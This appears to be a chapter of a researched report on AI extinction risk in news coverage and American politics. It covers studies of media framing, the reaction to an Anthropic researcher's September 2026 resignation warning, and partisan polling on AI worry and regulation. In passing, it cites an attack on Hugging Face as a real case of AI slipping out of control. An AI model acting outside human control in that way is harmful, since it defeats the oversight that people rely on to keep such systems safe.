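According to the broadest available count, media attention does little to decide which AI risks are debated. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language articles about AI from national news sites in 27 countries, dating from January 2022 to October 2024. This period includes the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that described some harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort the summaries into categories. This produced 16,312 articles, some in more than one category.

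One study started with 42,853 articles about AI, fewer than 3% of which mentioned existential risk. Among the articles about harm, 7.24% mentioned it, while 50.6% described harm to society, mostly economic damage and political deception, and 32.9% described legal and rights problems such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Environmental damage got even less attention than existential risk, at 1.86%.

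Critics of the coverage remember it differently. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes a flood of doomsday stories in 2023 and cites a June TIME cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". Both accounts may be right. A magazine cover and a passing remark on an inside page each count as one article, although far more people see the cover. A burst of coverage that lasted a few weeks is also hard to see in an average over almost three years.

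The 7.24% figure is rough. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand and compared GPT-4o's choices with their own. Across all categories, the model scored 0.60 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and it put 14.6% of the summaries in plainly wrong categories. Existential risk was one of six categories it handled well enough for the researchers to report. They could also download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably under-represented.

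*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, covered 12,385 articles from six countries. It used different categories, and the model scored higher, at 0.90. Of the American articles about harm, 20% fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes both chatbots with weak guardrails and machines that wipe out humanity, so the 20% is not the share about catastrophe.

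Both studies compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table leaves out outlets near the centre.

| Kind of harm | Sample | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | 27 countries | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| Environmental | 27 countries | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Misuse by malicious actors | United States | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | United States | 24.9% | 36.1% |
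| Socioeconomic and environmental | United States | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | United States | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The examples help explain the right's lead on discrimination. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets complained that mortgage software turned down applicants of colour. On AI safety, the right tended to write about losing control of civilisation and the left about unreliable chatbots, but the researchers found no partisan language in either. The American right-leaning group contained only about 460 articles, so small gaps mean little. Still, extinction was clearly not a left-wing subject in the press up to October 2024, and nothing in this coverage hinted at the party argument that followed two years later.

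After ChatGPT's release, the tone of AI coverage changed more clearly than its subject matter. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from before and after the release. The language of warning took up a much larger share of the later coverage, and journalists more often referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what they were. People worried about jobs, people worried about extinction, and politicians who haven't decided between the two can all agree with a headline that vague.

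The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They found less hype than critics assume, but the newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, and tended to present it as inevitable. Magalhães argues that presenting AI as inevitable served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who oppose the technology outright.

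### Who gets quoted?

Communication researchers use *standing* to mean having a voice in the news, as opposed to being talked about by others. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) measured standing in 1,588 articles from one quality paper and one tabloid in each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Eleven trained coders recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI.

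Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations. Business people (13.4%) and scientists (11.5%) supplied about two thirds of the rest, followed by other experts (6.3%) and politicians (3.2%). Politicians and business people were among the most enthusiastic about AI, while campaigners, citizens and other non-scientists were the most likely to describe it in apocalyptic terms.

Zai and colleagues also analysed the same articles with software, which put politicians at 32.8%, ten times the human coders' figure. The software counted named people who did something in a sentence, whether or not they offered an opinion. This is a good reason to be careful with any study that uses software to identify who is speaking.

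Zai and colleagues' sample ends on 17 November 2022, thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it covers a debate that politicians had hardly joined. They call that debate *event-driven*. No election or parliamentary vote schedules discussion of the subject, so coverage jumps when something happens, and journalists have more say than usual over how the event is interpreted. Zai and colleagues took this idea from earlier research and did not test it on AI.

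None of these studies measured how much of the coverage came from press releases. Allaham and colleagues removed websites that only distribute press releases, but did not check how many newspaper stories began as one. News events and publicity are hard to separate anyway. The 2023 extinction statement was a news event, but a nonprofit also arranged it, with a press release, so that journalists would write about it.

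### Jacob Coxon's post

The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, did more than any other event to put extinction into American politics. On the evening of 8 September 2026, he posted seven paragraphs on X saying that he had left the company that day and that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which developers build a model's basic abilities from huge amounts of data.

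Coxon's central claim was that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that this could happen by the end of the decade. He said this was not a marketing stunt. In a longer extract in The Washington Times (2026), he says that executives and senior researchers use sensible-sounding words with the press but express fear in private.

This claim is about what developers believe, so it is much easier to check than a claim about what AI will do. His colleagues confirmed it almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that staff really do think AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Marks also said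 senior employees were generally the most worried, and that researchers at OpenAI expressed support. Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

These people's warnings covered different periods. "By the end of the decade" meant within about four years, while Hubinger's "next decade" meant within ten. If his 10% were spread evenly over those ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%, though he may not think the danger is evenly spread. Journalists soon treated the two periods as the same. Some wrote that insiders expected a threat "this decade", and others wrote "in the next decade".

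Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Their value is unclear. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from pushing up Anthropic's valuation, which is true and makes him a better witness than an executive with stock to sell.

A top Pentagon official, however, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Neither side was neutral, since the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic and the alignment team's members had chosen their jobs because they were worried about AI.

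Hopkins reports that the post had 104 million views by Wednesday, and *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives 142 million after about 36 hours. Constantin cites a Bloomberg report that the figure had passed 150 million by Thursday. A view means that the post appeared on a screen, so the number of people who read it was certainly smaller.

### From a post to a party argument

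The *Wall Street Journal* ran the story within hours. Many politicians replied directly on X rather than waiting for a newspaper or a hearing. By Wednesday afternoon, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who usually talks about beating China, had called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the House, wanted a special session of Congress.

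Several of the most outspoken people already had proposals. Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, renewed his push for a bipartisan bill to require developers to build in a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. Common Dreams dates their plan to the week before Coxon resigned.

By Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, with only a handful of Republicans, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, but some Democrats objected privately that it would compete with existing committees. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon "I think he's wrong", but liked the proposal because it would save the lawmaker's own staff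 from learning about AI.

The Republicans who controlled both chambers of Congress were in less of a hurry. The House had four working days left before a six-week election break. On Monday 14 September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the break until lawmakers had passed safeguards. The same morning, PBS News carried an Associated Press guide for readers new to the subject, *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026).

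President Trump joined in that Monday with a run of posts calling the warnings a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy" against America and his own legacy, and accusing Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that he grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Speaking later by telephone to a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was on stage, he assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) adds that he attacked Amodei for wanting to slow down and said America must not lose to China.

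Trump had long opposed regulating AI, but he now told his supporters that the subject was another attack on him. Political scientists call such a signal from a trusted leader an *elite cue*. Polls taken afterwards can show whether voters followed it.

Some Republicans did not immediately agree with Trump. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relays a report by the broadcaster MS NOW that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took AI's risks seriously. Republicans in Congress rarely contradict Trump in such numbers, but a dozen is only about one in twenty of them, and a lawmaker can take AI's risks seriously without believing in extinction. Others sided with the president. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Republicans dismiss the warnings as a money grab by companies they distrust. That explanation doesn't easily answer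 a good question Trump himself had asked about why chief executives would want rules that might cripple their own firms.

The administration was divided too. Its Commerce Department had issued the June order against Anthropic's models, and Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes a quiet split among officials over whether to restrain the technology. On 30 September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Trump Handlers Cut Event* that Trump had ended a session with journalists when one began to challenge the word "hoax". Two days later, Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) summarised a Politico article on Senator Josh Hawley, a Trump ally whose populist campaign against AI was exposing a split in the party.

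In this episode, media attention came first, new participants joined within a day, and opposed camps formed within a week. The coverage changed as this happened. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026), published on 9 September, explains what researchers mean by a 10% chance of doom, while Axios' article of 15 September was about the president. Two articles prove little, but once Trump had spoken, a reporter could write about AI risk by asking Republicans whether they agreed with him, without having to judge whether Coxon was right.

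### Why did this warning spread?

Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had made much the same argument. As recently as July, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors had called for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Axios covered their essay in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), but the essay caused no comparable panic in Congress.

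Coxon's sacrifice cannot be the whole explanation either. Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to promise not to criticise the company. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected scientists in the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Both made news, but neither led dozens of members of Congress to demand action within a week.

The public agreement of colleagues still at Anthropic probably mattered more than Coxon's resignation. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* treats Hubinger's reply as the warning that alarmed Wall Street and Washington. Hubinger gave a probability, which the 2023 extinction statement had not done. Axios points out that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. People outside compare it with the risks they accept from a plane, a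 drug or a nuclear reactor, where almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

People also had a recent incident to connect with the warning. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) presents Coxon's resignation alongside the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. In 2023, the usual illustration of losing control of AI was a thought experiment about paper clips. By September 2026 there was a real example, and senators from both parties were questioning OpenAI about it. This fits well with the idea that events drive the debate, although the attack alone had not caused the same uproar in July.

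The timing also suited politics, because the midterm elections were exactly eight weeks away. VandeHei and Allen write that AI companies were already worried about public anger over data centres, power bills and lost jobs. Voters who disliked the industry for those reasons could easily believe that it was reckless about more serious risks.

Campaigners had also spent years preparing lawmakers for a moment like this. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff and helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. These figures don't show whether any lawmakers were persuaded. Lawmakers also heard from doubters at a private briefing that Rep. Min's office has publicised. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, told them "I don't think it's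 going to kill us", but he still wanted the government to pay for safety research.

Conservatives did some of this work. In May 2026 more than sixty of Trump's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, sent him a letter asking him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that the conservative group Humans First organised the letter, which compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation. Republicans who disagreed with Trump in September could therefore point to people in his own movement who had already done so.

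As the warnings spread, David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested instead that they were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the election and with the threat that open models pose to the leading companies. Sacks had earlier described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the AI safety movement over a decade, and that advocates had started paying popular video makers to reach the public. But the same report shows that this money bought little attention. ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, and a paid collaboration that it considered a success drew 1.6 million, about 1% of the figure for Coxon's post. The true gap is smaller, because watching a video takes far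 more attention than scrolling past a post. Donors could pay for briefings and draft bills, but there is no evidence that anyone arranged the resignation.

The most plausible account is that the Hugging Face attack made the warning believable, Hubinger's reply made it hard to dismiss as the view of one unhappy employee, and years of lobbying had given politicians something to ask for when reporters called. Luck and X's recommendation software presumably helped too, and one episode can't show how much each factor contributed.

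### What did the attention change?

The proposals changed very little. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), published the day after Coxon's post, lists several ideas that Congress was already considering, including the Stop Rogue AI Act, the AI Guardrails Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The post made these far better known, but lawmakers still disagreed over whether rules would help China, according to a Fox News report of 20 September, which WFMD carried as *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026).

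Media attention also did not decide which bill got a vote. In the last week before the break, Johnson planned to take up a narrow bill on data centres, the sort of tangible problem that had dominated the argument about AI before Coxon resigned. Republican leaders controlled the timetable, so they could let the House go home without voting on extinction risk, and Democrats could not change that despite the 150 million views. Many Democrats promised to act in 2027 if they won a majority.

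Two months of alarm had not produced a federal law on frontier AI. Anthropic was still circulating its draft federal bill in October, and Amodei was proposing principles for one in November. The governors of New York and Illinois had signed their states' laws before Coxon posted anything.

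## Has worry about AI extinction become partisan?

Since 2023, worry about AI ending humanity has become much more common among American liberals but has barely changed among conservatives. This gap had probably opened before President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" in September 2026, so his remark is unlikely to have caused it.

How divided Americans look on AI depends heavily on what they are asked. Headlines often conflate four attitudes: general unease about AI, worry that it could end humanity, trust in the companies and officials responsible for it, and support for regulation. A parent may want strict rules on children's chatbots but find talk of extinction absurd, and someone who fears extinction may distrust the government too much to want it in charge of AI.

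### Which side moved?

The polling company YouGov has the best evidence on worry about extinction, because it compares the same kinds of people at two dates. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the share of each group concerned about AI causing the end of humanity.

| | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 points |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 point |
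| Liberals minus conservatives | −3 points | +17 points | +20 points |

Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, but liberals are now much more worried than conservatives. The difference between the groups changed by 20 points, 19 of which came from increased worry among liberals. The small fall among conservatives could easily be chance, but the 20-point change is harder to attribute to chance. If each survey had included 300 people from each group, which is only an assumption, the margin of error on that change would be about 11 points.

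That margin assumes random samples, but YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes drawing respondents from an opt-in panel and weighting them by age, race, education, past votes and other factors. Weighting can't correct for every difference between people who join survey panels and everyone else, though a fixed bias would partly cancel out when the two years are compared.

YouGov had published its figures by 15 September 2026, the day after Trump's "hoax" posts. Interviews and analysis usually take several days, so the posts probably came too late to affect the answers. The publication date doesn't show whether the interviews took place before or after Jacob Coxon's warning on 8 September.

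An earlier survey suggests that some of the gap is older than both. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March, half a year before Coxon resigned, how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. In that survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The question did not name AI, so some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

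YouGov's comparison is also between ideological groups rather than parties' supporters, so the widening gap it shows is not direct evidence of partisan polarisation. Liberals and Democrats overlap so much that supporters of the two parties have very likely moved apart as well, but the size of that shift could be quite different.

The party gap was large after Trump spoke. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The seven-point difference between this 24-point gap and the earlier 17-point one can't be attributed to Trump, because the questions and groups differ, and "AI risks" includes job losses and fraud as well as extinction.

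### Unease without a party

General unease about AI has followed a different trend. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of being selected.

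Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports a survey of 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. Fifty per cent of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, counting independents who lean towards each party, were more concerned than excited about AI. In 2023 the figures were 59% and 46%. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts the gap at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, with Republicans more concerned.

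The parties' levels of concern converged from opposite directions, so the national figure barely changed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a total of 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Since younger voters lean left, part of the apparent political change may be a change among the young, who have more of their working lives ahead of them and more reason to worry about entry-level jobs.

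Democrats and Republicans also had fairly similar views on AI's overall effects. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026 and asked what effect AI would have on the United States over ten years. Forty-one per cent of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative effect.

The same survey found bigger partisan differences on particular subjects. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm to jobs (66% against 50%) and to the environment (58% against 37%), though the gap was smaller on privacy (74% against 65%). People who give the same answer about AI in general may therefore have quite different things in mind, and a politician who wanted to divide them could easily find an issue to use.

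### Trust changed sides

The clearest reversal is in views of the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares 2024 with a survey from 17 to 23 February 2026. It reports the percentages of respondents who had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

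| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| The US government | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| US companies | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| US companies | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Distrust of the government was 16 points higher among Republicans than Democrats when Joe Biden was president, and 13 points higher among Democrats under Trump, a swing of 29 points in about two years. People were probably responding to who was in the White House rather than reassessing the technical ability of federal regulators.

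Pew's 2025 article also reports a partisan split in trust over AI regulation. In a separate survey of 3,605 adults that March, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats.

Views of AI companies have also divided by party, though more for some companies than others. Axios (2026) reports its yearly poll with the research firm Harris on the reputations of well-known companies. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. Anthropic's party gap was only one point, even though it is the company most associated with warnings about AI. If Americans had come to see such warnings as left-wing, one might expect Republicans to rate Anthropic lower. But the company had also angered the Trump administration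 over military uses of its models, which presumably pleased some Democrats and makes the small gap harder to interpret.

Distrust might help explain the change in worry about extinction. People who think nobody competent is in charge have more reason to worry, and Democrats' confidence in both the government and the companies fell over roughly the same period in which liberals grew more worried. But this overlap is weak evidence that distrust caused the worry, and none of these polls tests the connection.

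### Regulation has majorities in both parties

Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In summer 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said too little, up from 77% and 53% in February and March. The gap between the parties narrowed from 24 points to 22, but sampling error could easily account for that.

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on the first of these surveys, quotes a researcher who says that demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue". Most people in both parties do want more regulation, but the gap between the parties is more than 20 points, much wider than the gap on AI's overall impact. Republicans were also over twice as likely as Democrats to think the current amount of regulation is about right.

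The article's claim that AI is "less polarized" than other subjects is based on a different question, about whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump at regulating AI. Seventy-three per cent of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so, a gap of 65 points. This was the smallest of the eight gaps measured, and the article contrasts it with gaps of 75 and 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. However, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's May tables also show a gap of 66 points on the cost of prescription drugs, only one point wider than the gap on AI. AI regulation did have the largest share of people who expected no difference between the two politicians, at 24%, which is consistent with the parties not yet having settled their positions on it.

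Figures for independents need particular care because they can depend heavily on how people are sorted by party. In those May tables, 72% of independents said the government had done too little, but Annenberg's August report gives 61% for the same round of interviews. For that report, Annenberg sorted people by party slightly differently, which raised the number of independents from 115 to 162.

Other polls also find majorities in both parties. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, published in the Cobb County Courier, reports that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation. It also reports that party made no significant difference after controlling for age, income, ideology and other characteristics. But controlling for ideology removes much of the partisan difference being tested, because ideology is one of the main ways in which Democrats and Republicans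 differ.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, in a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Eighty-six per cent wanted the most powerful systems to have a guaranteed off switch. The institute favours stronger rules, and an off switch is easy to support when no drawback is mentioned. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Change Research told voters that strict rules might give up America's lead to China, the main argument of Trump and David Sacks. A majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed between 3 and 7 April still chose stricter regulation.

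Republicans were also wary of regulation before the argument over extinction began. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Republicans were less supportive of government regulation, including policies on AI safety, but the parties agreed more about what AI would do. By 2023 a majority of the Republican officials supported regulation, and the gap showed signs of narrowing. Someone who generally prefers less government can be as worried as anyone about a technology and still dislike the idea of regulating it.

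### Reading the autumn polls

After Coxon's post and Trump's reply, several organisations asked the public about AI within about a month.

On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll, apparently the same one. "Terrified" overstates a finding of moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from 18 September, reported that most people worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

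Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 October, covered a survey by AP-NORC, the agency's polling partnership with the University of Chicago. The survey found concern in both parties about AI's effect on jobs, and little confidence in either party to manage the technology.

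These national majorities are compatible with a deep party divide on extinction. In a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), about 30% called themselves Republicans. If Quinnipiac's sample was similar, and all of the 27% who did not express concern about human survival were Republicans, then only 10% of Republicans (3 of every 30) were concerned, compared with 73% of the whole country. This extreme case is implausible, but the national figure alone doesn't rule it out.

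The evidence of cross-party agreement is stronger on regulation because the overall majority was larger. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Even if all of the remaining 14% were Republicans, 53% of Republicans (16 of every 30) would still have supported the standards.

The table compares the party and ideological gaps. Its columns show the percentage of each group that gave the worried, distrustful or pro-regulation answer.

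| Question | Poll | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Negative effect on the US | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| A technology could end the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Little confidence in AI companies | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
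| AI could end humanity (ideology) | YouGov, 2026 | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| Too little regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI risks very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

These results can all be right. The polls span fifteen months, during which AI became far more capable, and their questions cover different things. The size of the partisan gap also depends on which answers a pollster counts as worried. For example, if 80% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans were worried to some degree, but 50% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans were *very* worried, a pollster who counted everyone with any worry would report a gap of ten points, while one who counted only the very worried would report 25.

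People are also much more likely to agree that something could happen than that it will. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. "Don't care" is a little harsh on people who may think their vote can't affect the outcome, but the figures show that people can hold an alarming belief about AI without making it one of their main political concerns.

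Low salience may also explain why neither party had gained much from the subject by spring. In a poll of 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April, reported by Fox News (2026), 51% said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error.

### Beyond the United States

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Americans were more concerned about the use of AI in daily life than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. This comparison measures general concern, so it doesn't show whether people elsewhere worry less about extinction or divide over it along party lines.

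The September warnings reached Britain quickly. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, YouGov asked Britons whether *the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026) was a realistic or unrealistic prospect. The question was about plausibility, so respondents could call the prospect realistic without being worried about it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published that week, reported rising concern. American party loyalty can't explain a rise in Britain, though British voters were reading much of the same news. A national rise also doesn't show whether the gap between Labour and Conservative voters has widened.

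Party divisions over AI may differ between countries. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares German and American attitudes to controlling what AI systems say. It describes the regulation of online speech as less politicised in Germany, but predicts that Green Party supporters there would favour AI moderation because the party had campaigned for strict rules against misinformation and hate speech. It also suggests that Republicans in the United States might accept moderation more readily if its purpose was safety, since conservatives often talk about security and protection. The wording of a rule could therefore affect which party supports it. These predictions do not concern extinction, and German arguments about hate speech may not be a guide to German arguments about superintelligence.

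### Did party leaders cause the gap?

Polls alone cannot show why worry about AI has grown among liberals. Liberals may have reacted to Trump's closeness to the AI industry, to fears about jobs, or to advances in the technology. Some people who already feared AI may also have started to call themselves liberals, which would widen the gap between liberals and conservatives without anyone changing their mind about AI.

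Interviewing the same people twice helps test the last possibility. Annenberg's summer survey included 1,241 people from its earlier one, and the correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country, given about four months apart, was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. The national average barely moved, so either many individual changes cancelled out or people answered somewhat carelessly. In both cases, a trusted politician could influence opinions this unsettled.

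An experiment could isolate that influence by telling a random half of Republican respondents that Trump had called the warnings a hoax, telling the other half nothing, and then asking both how worried they were. Because the two groups would otherwise be alike on average, a difference in worry would be the effect of the cue. The test would probably understate that effect, since nearly everybody has now heard what Trump thinks. In Kahan's vaccine experiments, signs of group conflict made people with different outlooks disagree more, which gives some reason to expect an effect here. But Republicans also heard senators and some of Trump's own allies take the danger seriously, so the cue from their party was mixed.

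How people respond to warnings also seems to depend on who gives them. In message tests by Engagious (2026), liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment that ran from 21 August to 1 November 2026, tests the related idea that people judge AI differently depending on which part of their identity they have in mind. Participants first said what consequences they expected from AI. They were then randomly assigned to different exercises, one of which asked them to reflect on their economic identity. Afterwards they divided $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI, and gave their views on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The experiment can show whether a reminder of identity changes people's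 priorities, but it doesn't test cues from party leaders or measure views on extinction. Coxon's post and Trump's reply happened to appear while it was running, which need not bias the comparison as long as assignment was random throughout.

A widely reported study from the summer is sometimes taken as proof that AI is already a party issue. Dolan (2026) describes it for the website PsyPost in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. For the study, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose economically from AI. They asked about prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for grouping people who answer many questions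 in similar ways, and found four types of belief.

People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans. Optimists preferred policies to help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs were aligned with existing political preferences, and the researchers concluded that politicians could exploit the divisions. That is a reasonable warning about how the politics of jobs might change, but it doesn't cover extinction. Dolan also writes that voters tend to adopt their leaders' view of a new technology. A survey taken at one time can't establish this, because it doesn't measure people's views before and after a leader speaks.

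Fear of losing a job to AI seems to be becoming partisan. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which uses the polling firm Gallup's panel of workers, found that the parties were indistinguishable on this fear through 2025 but differed by 4.2 points by early 2026. Differences in education and work did not explain the gap. The paper also found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in the first quarter of 2026, but this difference became statistically insignificant after accounting for education. It reversed when the comparison was also limited to people in the same occupations and industries, because Democrats held more of the jobs in which people use AI.

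Magistro now plans to follow these economic beliefs over time, with funding from the Russell Sage Foundation. No existing dataset tracks how attitudes to AI at work evolve, according to the foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. YouGov will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, asking about jobs, wages and prices. Researchers will need to ask separately whether Republicans followed Trump on extinction.

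## What did parties and donors do with AI risk in the 2026 US elections?

Political groups focused on AI spent more than $70 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Much of their advertising never mentioned AI, and very little mentioned extinction. Some advocates of stricter AI rules still declared victory when Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November.

### Who paid, and for what?

Most of the money went through *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks did most of the spending, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

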